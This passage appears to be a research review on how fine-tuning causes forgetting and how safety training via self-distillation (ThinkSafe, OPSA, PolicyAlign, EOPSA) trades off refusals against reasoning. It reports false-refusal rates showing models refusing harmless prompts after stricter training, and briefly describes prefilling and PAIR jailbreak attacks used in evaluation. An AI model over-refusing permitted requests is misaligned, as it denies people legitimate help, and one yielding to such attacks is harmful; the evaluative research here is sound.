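A developer usually can't test everything a model knew before fine-tuning. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose predicting forgetting from the new task alone. Their predictor is the average KL divergence from the original model $p_0$ to the fine-tuned model $p_\theta$ over the new task's prompts:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

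They also call this forward KL, but it measures drift from the original model, whereas the forward KL in SFT measures the distance from the training data to the target model.

The researchers needed hundreds of training runs to search for a predictor of forgetting, so they used a small image network. It had learned to classify pictures of clothing and to label each handwritten digit with any even digit if it was even, or any odd digit if it was odd. For a picture of a 4, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. The researchers then continued training the network on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

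Many different output distributions can score 100% on this task. One SFT dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while another randomly labelled even digits 0 or 4 and odd digits 1 or 5. RL rewarded any digit of the right parity. At a given accuracy, the network forgot more under some of these methods than others, but a single curve relating forgetting to KL divergence fit the results from all of them and accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$). Measures of how much the weights changed reached an $R^2$ of at most 0.58, and measures of change in internal activations at most 0.55.

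#### Why correct samples from the model stay close

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the closest way to become always correct is to keep the original model's correct answers in their original proportions. Call the set of correct answers $S$. For any distribution $q$ that gives only correct answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p_0(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \log p_0(S)$$

The last term is the same for every $q$. The term before it is zero only if $q$ equals $p_0(\cdot \mid S)$, the distribution left after discarding the original model's wrong answers and rescaling the rest.

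In the example with answers A, B and C, discarding C leaves A with a probability of 0.75 and B with 0.25. The KL divergence of this distribution from the original model is $-\ln 0.4$, or about 0.92. A model that always answered A would have a divergence of 1.20, and one that always answered B would have a divergence of 2.30. All three models would be right every time, but the one that always answered B would be furthest from the original.

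On-policy RL repeats this filtering in small steps, using samples from the current model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, it converges to the distribution closest to the starting model's among those that produce only correct answers. They acknowledge that neural networks generally don't meet those conditions.

They also tested the idea directly. For each digit image, they calculated the correct output distribution closest to the original network's, drew labels from it and trained the network on them with SFT. The network forgot less than it did with RL. So SFT can preserve prior knowledge very well if someone can supply the right targets, which is much harder for open-ended text.

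#### Evidence from language models

Shenfeld and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and software tools. For SFT, the mathematics answers came from DeepSeek-R1 and the science answers from GPT-4o, so these experiments again compared imitating another model with RL. As the model learned the new tasks, RL barely changed its average performance on six older benchmarks, while SFT lowered it substantially. SFT showed the same trade-off on the science task with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. Across the language-model runs, KL divergence predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.71.

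On the science task, they also tested whether RL retains more because it samples from the current model or because it usually makes wrong answers less probable. Sampling from the current model explained the difference. A simple form of REINFORCE that trained only on correct fresh samples retained about as much as GRPO, while SimPO, which makes wrong answers from a fixed dataset less probable, resembled SFT.

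None of the six older benchmarks contains harmful requests, so the results don't show that drift on a new task predicts the loss of refusals. A model trained on arithmetic problems, as in He and colleagues' work, might answer such problems almost as before but begin its replies to dangerous requests very differently. A developer concerned about refusals can measure drift on harmful prompts directly, since a safety test set is small.

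### Where KL divergence misleads

Chen and colleagues checked the proposed relation in their own smaller models. Each cell gives the KL divergence from the original model on the new task, and then the average drop on the other tests.

| Model and task | Self-SFT | SFT on the 70B model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
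| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IFEval | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

GRPO has the smallest divergence and the smallest drop in every row, as *RL's Razor* predicts. But in four of the six comparisons between the two kinds of SFT, the model with the smaller divergence forgot more. In Qwen on MMLU, for example, Self-SFT produced a third as much divergence as the other kind of SFT but a slightly larger drop. Over all 18 results, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52.

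Part of that weak correlation probably comes from mixing tasks. GRPO on Countdown moved Llama by a KL divergence of 70.6 without any average loss, while SFT on IFEval moved it by 61.1 and Llama lost 26.2 points. Divergences on different tasks evidently aren't comparable. The team also estimated each value from only 100 examples. The reversals within a single task are harder to dismiss, although some of the differences in drop are small. In these models, KL divergence clearly separated RL from SFT but was a poor guide for choosing between two SFT datasets.

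### A teacher that scores the model's own text

RL needs a way to tell whether an answer is right, and many tasks have none. On-policy distillation replaces the reward with a teacher. The target model answers a prompt, and the teacher scores each token of the answer without writing one itself. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from October 2025, gives the penalty for token $y_t$ as

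$$d_t = \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The average penalty over the target model's samples is the reverse KL between the target model's and the teacher's next-token distributions. If the target model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the penalty is $\ln 60$, or about 4.1. If both give it 0.6, the penalty is zero.

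In one example, a small Qwen3 model was asked how many whole ice cubes would remain in a hot frying pan. It treated the question as pure arithmetic and got it wrong. A much larger Qwen3 model gave the highest penalties to the tokens that began the phrases that led to the wrong answer. The wrong number at the end received no penalty, because it followed predictably from the text before it. An RL reward would have penalized the whole answer without identifying where the mistake began.

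This detailed feedback reduces the compute needed for training. Thinking Machines Lab cites a comparison from Alibaba's Qwen team in which RL raised a model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 55.0% to 67.6% using 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% using 1,800. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes a larger use of the method in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with more than ten specialised teachers scoring the model's own samples.

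#### The original model as teacher

Sampling from the target model does not by itself keep it close to the original. Training with a separate teacher moves the target model towards that teacher, and the target can pick up the teacher's dispositions, such as those in Tang and Yen's experiments. If the teacher is the original model, training moves the target back towards its starting point.

Thinking Machines Lab used on-policy distillation to restore instruction following in an assistant that it had trained on internal company documents. The original model, Qwen3-8B, scored 85% on IFEval, an instruction-following test, and 18% on questions about the documents. Training on documents alone raised the knowledge score to 43% but cut the IFEval score to 45%. When 30% of the training data was chat data with answers written by Qwen3-8B, the knowledge score was 36% and the IFEval score was 79%. On-policy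 distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as teacher then raised the knowledge score to 41% and the IFEval score to 83%.

The chat data also preserved more instruction following when Qwen3-8B wrote the answers than when the larger Qwen3-32B did. But no mixture of documents and chat kept the original IF-eval score, and neither did chat alone. Training only a small set of added weights didn't prevent the loss either, and the model learned less about the documents.

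#### The same model with a demonstration

The original model is a poor teacher for a task it can't do. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* addresses this by putting a demonstration in the teacher's prompt. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the right software tool for 42% of requests without a demonstration and for all of them with a relevant one. On this task, adding the demonstration to the prompt moved the model's output distribution 0.68 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) from the original model's, while SFT on the demonstrations moved it 1.26 nats.

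*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* reports that models learned tool use, science questions and medical questions better with on-policy self-distillation than with SFT, without significant loss on six general benchmarks. When one model learned the three skills in turn, it lost earlier skills with SFT but retained them with on-policy self-distillation. The benchmarks did not include harmful requests.

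The method also taught new facts. The researchers trained the model on questions about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after its original training data ended. The model gave fully correct answers to 80% of the test questions after SFT and 89% after on-policy self-distillation. On questions that used the facts indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid, the scores were 80% and 98%.

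This method compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position, so training can raise the probability of a name the student did not write. If the teacher scored only the tokens the student wrote, the student could hardly learn an unfamiliar name. Thinking Machines Lab's version used only those tokens, which may be one reason the lab first taught the student the company documents by ordinary training.

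The researchers derived their method from reverse KL but found that forward KL between the token probabilities worked best. This suggests that the direction of the divergence at each token matters less than whether the current model generated the text.

Self-distillation depends on the model's ability to use a demonstration. On the science task, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with it than with SFT, while models with 7 and 14 billion parameters did better by four and seven points, respectively. Training took about four times as long as SFT. The method also worked poorly for turning a model that answered directly into one that reasoned in writing first. Staying close to the original would make such a large change difficult.

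#### A theory of overwriting

*Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why self-distillation may cause less forgetting. It represents reasoning as a path through a graph. Most steps are routine, such as rewriting an expression in an equivalent form, but the solution depends on a few difficult ones. The teacher receives a hint that names only the difficult steps.

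In this graph model, self-distillation changes probabilities only at the points where those difficult steps begin. SFT changes them at every point along the demonstrated path, including routine steps that other tasks also use, and can overwrite what the model learned there. The proof assumes that the original model already handles routine steps well and that tasks compete only over those steps. It also gives each transition in the graph its own parameters. A language model uses the same weights for many kinds of reasoning, so a small change at one step could still affect others.

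### Why a model can forget by training on its own answers

Shenfeld and colleagues' filtering argument implies that Self-SFT should be close to ideal, because the initial model's correct answers to a prompt follow the always-correct distribution nearest to that model. But on IFEval, Self-SFT moved Llama-3.2-1B 20 times as far as GRPO did, with a divergence of 52.4 compared with 2.6.

Thinking Machines Lab sampled answers from Qwen3-32B to a broad set of chat prompts and trained the same model on them with SFT, without filtering them. In expectation, the model had nothing to learn from its own answers, but its IF-eval score fell at every practical learning rate.

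The proposed explanation is that the expected update is zero, but the update from any one batch usually isn't. If a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, a batch of four samples contains two of each only 37.5% of the time. The other batches push the model toward whichever answer appears more often. Once its weights have changed, the saved answers no longer come from the current model, and errors can accumulate. On-policy distillation draws new samples from the model as it changes, and the fixed teacher keeps pulling the model back toward the teacher's behavior.

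This is a reason to expect some forgetting from training on a fixed dataset, but the studies of self-generated text differ in ways that affect how much the model forgets.

#### Which answers enter the data

Chen and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt and kept all the correct ones. A prompt the model solved every time supplied five training responses, and one it never solved supplied none. Self-SFT therefore trained the model most on prompts it could already solve reliably. Yang and colleagues' rewriting instead kept every prompt.

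Selection can't fully explain the decline, because Thinking Machines Lab saw one without filtering its samples. Chen and colleagues also kept training on the model's successes, resampling every epoch, but saw little forgetting.

#### How hard the training pushes

The learning rate affects how far each batch moves the weights. Chen and colleagues repeated Self-SFT with a rate of 0.00001 instead of 0.0001. The model forgot less but didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task, even when they extended training to ten epochs. Good retention in a study with a low learning rate can therefore be partly due to the model having learned less.

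Chen and colleagues used 10,000 to 13,000 training prompts for each task, while many of Yang and colleagues' runs used only 2,000 examples. The Self-SFT experiments are therefore a harsher test than most of the rewriting experiments, but neither study shows what would happen under the other's settings.

#### What the comparison is with

Training on rewritten answers can cause less forgetting than SFT on reference answers and still cause more than RL. Yang and colleagues compared rewrites with a dataset's reference answers, which were often terse or in an unfamiliar style. Chen and colleagues compared self-generated answers mainly with RL, a stronger method. Their outside answers came from a modern chat model that probably wrote much as the smaller models did, which left less mismatch for self-generated text to remove.

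*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* comes closest to a direct test. The researchers saved answers that the model gave with a demonstration in its prompt, then used them for ordinary SFT, which is close to Yang and colleagues' procedure. On the software tools task, this worked better than SFT on the demonstrations themselves but worse than on-policy training with the same teacher. The comparison measured how well the model learned the task, so the order may not be the same for forgetting.

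#### Which behaviour the test measures

Fraser and colleagues measured compliance with harmful requests in their self-answer control, while Thinking Machines Lab measured instruction following. These results don't conflict, because a model can follow formatting instructions less precisely and still refuse to help with a crime.

Chen and colleagues came closest to resolving the dispute for safety, because they tested models trained on both fixed and resampled self-generated data. Publishing separate safety scores for the two groups would show whether the models that forgot general abilities also refused fewer harmful requests.

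## Adding safety with a teacher's answers or the model's own

In most of the experiments so far, researchers taught a model another skill and then checked whether it still refused harmful requests. Developers also need to add or restore refusals in models that already reason well. The training responses are then safety demonstrations, and training on them may weaken the model's reasoning.

### The safety tax

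The "safety tax" is the reasoning ability that a model loses through safety training. *ThinkSafe* credits the term to Huang and colleagues (2025), whose DirectRefusal data give every refusal the same line of thought. After training on 1,000 DirectRefusal examples, Qwen3-0.6B's average score on four reasoning tests fell from 44.95% to 40.62%. The model also refused 83.6% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 5.2%.

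Other datasets contain genuine reasoning by a stronger model. SafeChain has 40,000 responses, with their reasoning, from a DeepSeek model. *ThinkSafe* names this teacher as DeepSeek-R1, but *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) names a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1. For STAR-1, a larger model reasoned about harmful requests, guided by written safety policies, and a language model judge picked the best 1,000 examples.

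A teacher may reason very differently from the student, so training on the teacher's refusals could also disrupt how the student solves mathematics problems. Having the student write its own refusals is meant to avoid this.

### Getting refusals from the model itself

Yang and colleagues' rewriting method needs a good reference answer to rewrite, so it doesn't work with a bare list of harmful requests. The model's unaided answers aren't useful either if it usually complies with such requests. *ThinkSafe* assumes that such a model can often still recognise harm and explain it, but that its tendency to follow instructions interferes.

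The method uses SafeChain's prompts, which are already labeled harmful or harmless. The researchers add an instruction before each harmful prompt: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." They call this refusal steering. A frozen copy of the model then writes its reasoning and a refusal. It answers the harmless prompts without an added instruction. The researchers discard responses that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, flags as unsafe, and run ordinary SFT on the rest. The training pairs leave out the instruction, so the model learns to refuse without it.

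Steering usually worked. The classifier rejected only 0.16% of Qwen3-8B's steered responses and, in the worst case, 12.86% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B's. These models could evidently write a refusal when told to, but refusing a request already labelled harmful is much easier than noticing the harm unaided. Part of the safety knowledge comes from the labels and the classifier, although the model writes the reasoning and the response itself.

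Plain commands worked best. When the researchers instead told Qwen3-0.6B to evaluate the risks of a prompt or examine its harmful intent, training the model on its responses left it less safe.

A base model has never had safety training, so it may have no refusals to bring out. A developer would then probably need a teacher's answers. Bianchi and colleagues, for example, used answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo to make LLaMA safer.

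### The closest safe distribution

The theoretical argument for self-generated refusals uses the same identity as Shenfeld and colleagues' argument about correct answers, with "safe" in place of "correct". For a given prompt, let $p_0$ be the original model's distribution over responses, $S$ the set of responses that the classifier accepts, and $\alpha$ the total probability that $p_0$ gives to $S$. Discarding the responses outside $S$ and rescaling gives the filtered distribution $p_0^+$, which equals $p_0/\alpha$ on $S$.

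Now take any distribution $r$ that produces only accepted responses. Inside $S$, $p_0$ equals $\alpha p_0^+$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p_0) = \sum_{y \in S} r(y)\log\frac{r(y)}{\alpha\, p_0^+(y)} = \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p_0^+) - \log\alpha$$

The last step holds because the probabilities in $r$ add up to 1. Only the KL term on the right depends on $r$, and it is zero only when $r$ equals $p_0^+$, so the model's own filtered distribution is the closest safe distribution to the original model.

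Suppose a model complies with a harmful request with probability 0.90, and gives refusal A with probability 0.08 and refusal B with probability 0.02. Then $\alpha$ is 0.10, and the filtered distribution gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. Its distance from the original is

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.08} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.02} = \ln 10 \approx 2.30 \text{ nats}$$

A teacher that prefers B might give A 0.2 and B 0.8. Its distance is

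$$0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.08} + 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.02} \approx 3.13 \text{ nats}$$

Both targets always refuse. The extra 0.83 nats come entirely from the teacher's preference for a refusal that the student would seldom write.

#### What steering changes

The lemma applies to the model's unsteered responses, and steering can change the relative probabilities of its refusals. If the instruction raised A to 0.72 and B to 0.18, both would be nine times as probable as before, and the filtered distribution would stay at 0.8 and 0.2. But if it raised each to 0.45, the filtered distribution would become 0.5 and 0.5, which is 0.22 nats further from the original model than the closest safe target.

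*ThinkSafe* gives an upper limit of $\log(1+V)$ for this distortion. Let $w$ be an accepted response's steered probability divided by its original probability, and let $V$ be the variance of $w$ under $p_0^+$, divided by the square of its mean under $p_0^+$. In the example where both refusals rise to 0.45, $w$ is 5.6 for A and 22.5 for B. $V$ is then 0.56 and the limit is 0.45 nats, about twice the actual distortion.

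The comparison with a teacher also has to include the harmless prompts. If a share $\lambda$ of the prompts is harmful, the teacher's average distance from the original model minus ThinkSafe's is

$$(1-\lambda)\,G_b + \lambda\,G_h - \lambda H$$

$G_b$ and $G_h$ are the teacher's extra distances on harmless and harmful prompts, and $H$ is the distortion from steering. ThinkSafe's targets are closer on average than the teacher's whenever this expression is positive. On harmful prompts alone, the teacher's targets can be closer. In the example, a teacher that gave A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3 would have an extra distance of only 0.03 nats, compared with 0.22 from steering. On harmless prompts, ThinkSafe has no extra distance because the model samples its own answers without steering, while the teacher usually has some.

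All of this describes the training targets, but a model fine-tuned on a finite set of samples from a close target can still drift, as Chen and colleagues' Self-SFT models did. Direct evidence about the real targets is also limited. ThinkSafe's safety data had a perplexity of 1.55 under the original Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 7.35 for STAR-1's, which fits the theory. But perplexity also falls when responses resemble one another, and steered refusals may well be repetitive.

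### ThinkSafe compared with teacher-written data

The researchers measured the percentage of harmful responses on HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak, and the percentage of false refusals on the safe prompts in XSTest. They averaged the four percentages, which we call the failure rate; lower is better. Each cell in the table gives the failure rate, followed by average accuracy on four tests of mathematics and science.

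| Model | Before training | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.22 / 44.95 | 45.27 / 39.86 | 41.92 / 41.69 | 29.65 / 43.97 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.27 / 64.87 | 37.58 / 60.93 | 25.61 / 65.02 | 17.38 / 64.39 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.57 / 76.08 | 29.44 / 78.68 | 15.44 / 78.59 | 4.50 / 78.42 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 39.11 / 67.68 | 33.73 / 64.07 | 13.59 / 64.51 | 19.09 / 67.57 |

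On Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe cut the failure rate from 19.57 to 4.50. The harmful-response rate on HarmBench fell from 35.05% to 9.14%, and false refusals rose only from 0.40% to 1.20%. On Qwen3-32B, ThinkSafe cut the failure rate from 19.72 to 5.58 and left reasoning almost unchanged.

The safety tax does not appear in every model. Both teacher-written datasets lowered reasoning scores in Qwen3-0.6B and R1-Distill-8B, but every method in the table raised them in Qwen3-8B. Nearly all of ThinkSafe's gain in Qwen3-8B came from GPQA, where the original model scored 50.69%, slightly below the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. That baseline looks unusually low, so the gain may be due more to the test than to better reasoning.

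STAR-1 made R1-Distill-8B safer than ThinkSafe did, with harmful-response rates averaging 14.1% over the three tests, compared with 24.9% for ThinkSafe. But with STAR-1, the model also lost three points in reasoning and had a false-refusal rate of 12.0%, compared with 1.6% for ThinkSafe. The two datasets also differ greatly in size and in their prompts, so this row doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the responses.

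SafeChain is a closer comparison because ThinkSafe uses its prompts. Training on SafeChain's teacher-written responses raised Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful responses on StrongReject from 4.47% to 38.95%. This may be partly because SafeChain kept a prompt only if all five responses sampled for it were safe, which favours requests that the teacher already handled easily.

Llama Guard 3 both filtered ThinkSafe's training data and judged which test responses were harmful, so a model could have learned to satisfy this classifier in particular. Filtering the data with a different classifier, WildGuard, gave Qwen3-8B a failure rate of 5.05, so the choice of filter mattered little, although Llama Guard 3 still judged the results.

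#### Refusals without reasoning

The researchers also removed the reasoning from the refusals and kept it in the harmless answers. R1-Distill-8B's failure rate rose from 19.1 to 33.7, and its reasoning score fell from 67.6% to 64.1%. Qwen3-4B's reasoning score fell from 77.2% to 57.8%. Qwen3-0.6B was an exception on safety, with a slightly lower failure rate. The model's own words were used in both versions of the training data, so authorship can't explain these differences. A model that learns to think before some answers but not others may become less reliable at thinking in general.

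### Exchanging data between models

A teacher can do harm even when it is about the same size as the student. *ThinkSafe* tested this by having Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B write steered data for each other, and Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points on reasoning after training on DeepSeek's data.

R1-Distill-1.5B was the weaker reasoner of the two, so some decline in Qwen3-1.7B would be unsurprising. But Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points and fell to about 42%, well below the 54% that R1-Distill-1.5B itself scored. If the exchanged data included answers to harmless prompts, as ThinkSafe's data normally do, training on those long stretches of unfamiliar reasoning could have caused much of the loss.

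In the other direction, training on Qwen's data reduced R1-Distill-1.5B's failure rate by 14.3 points, while training on its own data reduced it by only 8.0. For R1-Distill-7B, the reductions were 25.3 points with Qwen3-8B's data and 14.3 with its own. Reasoning suffered in every exchange. The DeepSeek models therefore became safer with another model's refusals than with their own, but their reasoning also declined more.

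### Filtering without an instruction

The lemma supports training on a model's own safe responses, sampled without steering, but the version the team tested did not work. They sampled five responses to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe, as SafeChain's developers did. After training on the remaining responses, Qwen3-8B's failure rate rose slightly, from 19.6 to 21.3.

The rule explains much of this. If a model responds safely with probability 0.10, as in the example with refusals A and B, all five responses are safe once in 100,000 attempts. If the probability is 0.95, the rule keeps the prompt 77% of the time. Training therefore mainly covers requests the model already refuses.

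A less strict rule would keep a prompt if any of its five responses were safe. If each response had a 0.10 probability of being safe, this rule would keep 41% of prompts, without distortion from steering. The researchers don't report testing it, so the failure is stronger evidence against one strict filter than against unsteered responses.

### Fresh answers instead of saved ones

ThinkSafe's training data come from a frozen copy of the model, so they become more off-policy as the model changes. Fu and colleagues suspected that this adds to the safety tax even when the model generated the data itself. Their method, OPSA, applies on-policy self-distillation to safety. The teacher, a frozen copy of the model, is given an instruction to refuse harmful prompts and help with harmless ones, instead of a demonstration.

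They compared OPSA with SafeChain's teacher-written responses and with their own reproduction of ThinkSafe. All three methods used SafeChain's prompts and trained all of the model's weights. The failure rate in this table is an average over five tests, because they added harmless prompts from WildJailbreak. The reasoning score covers mathematics, science and programming.

| Model | Before training | Teacher's responses | Own saved responses | Own fresh responses |
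|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40.2 / 51.7 | 29.0 / 39.1 | 17.3 / 44.3 | 11.8 / 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.6 / 71.4 | 24.8 / 66.3 | 10.2 / 67.8 | 7.1 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.7 / 84.0 | 20.7 / 84.3 | 3.9 / 83.3 | 3.6 / 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 44.2 / 61.2 | 31.7 / 59.8 | 30.8 / 57.6 | 21.9 / 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 33.0 / 73.0 | 21.1 / 69.5 | 9.2 / 71.1 | 6.9 / 71.8 |

The safety tax averaged 4.5 points over the five models with the teacher's responses, 3.5 with saved self-generated responses and 0.4 with fresh ones. Most of the improvement in safety came from replacing the teacher's responses with saved self-generated ones, which cut the average failure rate from 25.5 to 14.3. Fresh responses cut it further, to 10.3, and accounted for most of the improvement in reasoning. In two of the five models, Qwen3-8B and R1-Distill-1.5B, the saved self-generated responses reduced reasoning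 performance more than the teacher's did.

The extra test also revealed false refusals that XSTest had missed. Models trained on saved responses refused at most 5.1% of XSTest's safe prompts, but between 7.6% and 27.0% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. Before training, they had refused no more than 0.5% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. Training with OPSA led to fewer of these refusals in four of the five models, but Qwen3-1.7B still refused 20.8% of the prompts after it.

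#### What made the difference

OPSA and ThinkSafe differ in more than how fresh the responses are. OPSA uses the frozen copy's probabilities for every possible token, whereas SFT uses only the token in the training response. OPSA also uses a stricter refusal instruction and adds an instruction for harmless prompts.

An experiment in *ThinkSafe* suggests that the full probabilities matter a good deal. The researchers kept the saved responses to harmless prompts but trained Qwen3-0.6B to match the original model's probabilities for every token in them, which directly penalises drift on those prompts.

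| Method, on Qwen3-0.6B | Failure rate | Reasoning | Hours, including data generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkSafe | 29.65 | 43.97 | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe with full probabilities | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.45 |
| GRPO with a safety reward | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |

The modified version reasoned almost as well as the on-policy methods and had the lowest failure rate, without generating new responses during training. This is only weak evidence because it comes from one small model, but a developer with limited computing power would have good reason to try the modified version first.

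#### Attacks on the trained models

Fu and colleagues also attacked the models with prompts designed to defeat their refusals. OPSA's advantage was clearest against prefilling, where the attacker writes a compliant opening into the model's reasoning. On R1-Distill-8B, prefilling succeeded 8.2% of the time after ThinkSafe and 0.4% after OPSA. It never succeeded on Qwen3-1.7B or Qwen3-8B after OPSA.

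OPSA did worse against PAIR, in which another language model keeps revising the request after seeing the target's responses. It was more vulnerable than ThinkSafe in three of the five models, including Qwen3-8B, where PAIR succeeded 12.8% of the time against OPSA and 8.6% against ThinkSafe. With either method, when Qwen3-1.7B was attacked 339 times for each of 159 harmful behaviours, at least one attempt succeeded for every behaviour.

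### What the teacher sees

In self-distillation, the teacher and the student start as the same model, so the teacher's added instruction is the only source of new behaviour. Fu and colleagues measure the instruction's effect with the teacher flip rate, the share of harmful requests for which the instruction turns an unsafe response into a safe one.

GPT-5.5 wrote 30 candidate instructions. A mild one, which told the model never to comply with harmful prompts and to refuse silently, flipped 11% of Qwen3-0.6B's responses. A strict one, which also forbade safer versions, academic discussion and partial answers with disclaimers, flipped 77.5%. After training with small datasets, the harmful-response rate on HarmBench was 73.0% with the mild instruction and 5.1% with the strict one.

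The paper's detailed results show that stronger instructions increased false refusals, although the paper says they did not. On harmless WildJailbreak prompts, the false-refusal rate averaged 0.3% with the mild instruction and 23.5% with the strict one. The other two models showed the same trend. A strict instruction gives the student more to learn, including a tendency to refuse too much.

#### A written policy as the instruction

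Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, put a complete safety policy in the teacher's prompt. Organisations often publish such policies before anyone has collected examples of good responses, and the method is meant to train on the policy directly. A strong language model first writes requests that would violate the policy. On-policy self-distillation on these requests then trains the target model to follow the policy without having it in its prompt.

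Not every invented request is useful, so the team ranks them by

$$s = \bar\ell(y_S) - \bar\ell(y_T)$$

where $y_S$ is the student's response, $y_T$ is the teacher's, and $\bar\ell$ is the average log-probability per token under the student. This is the same average that PoFT uses as its preference score. If the student scores its own response at −0.3 and the policy-guided one at −1.8, $s$ is 1.5 and the request ranks high. If the policy-guided response scores −0.4, $s$ is only 0.1, because the policy hardly changes what the model would say.

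Wu and colleagues compared this with SFT on safe answers written by the model that had invented the requests. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in percent.

| Method | Harmful responses | Safe XSTest prompts answered | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.5 | 94.4 | 43.8 |
| Policy in the prompt, no training | 19.3 | 85.2 | 44.9 |
| SFT on another model's safe answers | 8.0 | 81.6 | 38.0 |
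| PolicyAlign | 7.0 | 88.8 | 44.6 |

SFT and PolicyAlign made the model about equally safe, but SFT lowered its general ability by nearly six points. The larger Qwen2.5-14B lost five points with SFT and none with PolicyAlign. The team did not test SFT on the model's own saved responses, so the gap could be due to the source of the answers, whether they were freshly generated, or both.

The trained student was also much safer than the same model with the policy in its prompt, even though the teacher also had the policy in its prompt. Most of the difference came from adversarial requests. The student may have learned a general habit of refusing that still works when a cleverly worded request would distract a model from a long policy.

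### Which tokens the training changes

A safety instruction changes the teacher's wording throughout a response, but only some of those changes concern safety. Fu and colleagues compared the original Qwen3-0.6B with a copy given a safety instruction on 500 harmful requests. The two differed most in the first ten tokens and much less after the thirtieth. Some of the largest differences were in words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Certainly". This fits the earlier finding that safety training mostly affects how a reply begins.

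They argue that SFT spreads the training signal over the whole response, while OPSA concentrates it on these early decisions. As evidence, they show that OPSA's models are closer to the instructed teacher at the tokens that matter. But OPSA trains the model to match that teacher, so this result would be likely even if their explanation for its better safety were wrong.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, restrict training to the tokens where they expect it to help. They first test how much of a response the teacher can usefully correct by having the student begin a reply to a harmful request and the instructed teacher finish it. As the student's opening gets longer, the teacher less often brings the reply back to safety. They therefore train on short responses at first and allow longer ones once the teacher can bring at least 75% of them back to safety. In their main example, the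 limit rose from 128 to 1,024 tokens after 50 training steps.

They then choose among the remaining tokens by comparing the student's most likely next word with the teacher's. A change from "The" to "But" or "Wait" may mark a turn towards refusal, and one from "make" to "check" a turn towards considering the risk. A language model lists such words in advance. The loss includes only the chosen tokens, an average of about seven per response in Qwen3-1.7B.

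Each cell gives the percentage of safe responses to harmful requests, then the percentage of false refusals, then the average reasoning score.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.4 / 0.2 / 62.8 | 45.2 / 1.4 / 66.7 |
| STAR-1 | 88.3 / 22.8 / 57.3 | 92.0 / 29.2 / 66.3 |
| ThinkSafe | 79.5 / 2.6 / 60.3 | 70.4 / 4.2 / 64.8 |
| OPSA | 88.7 / 10.6 / 59.9 | 93.4 / 12.6 / 65.7 |
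| EOPSA | 91.2 / 6.2 / 61.7 | 96.1 / 14.6 / 66.7 |

These results weaken the case that fresh responses protect reasoning. Fu and colleagues found that OPSA preserved reasoning better than ThinkSafe by four points in Qwen3-1.7B, but in Liu and colleagues' tests it did slightly worse. The same was true of Qwen3-4B. The reasoning gains from EOPSA are also small compared with the variation between test runs, which reached two or three points on GPQA. The on-policy methods made both models safer than ThinkSafe did, but they also caused more false refusals.

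Training on STAR-1's teacher answers again made a DeepSeek model much safer than ThinkSafe did. It also preserved more of R1-Distill-7B's reasoning ability, but the model refused 29.2% of harmless prompts. A developer who measured only harmful responses and reasoning would have missed these refusals and preferred the teacher's answers.

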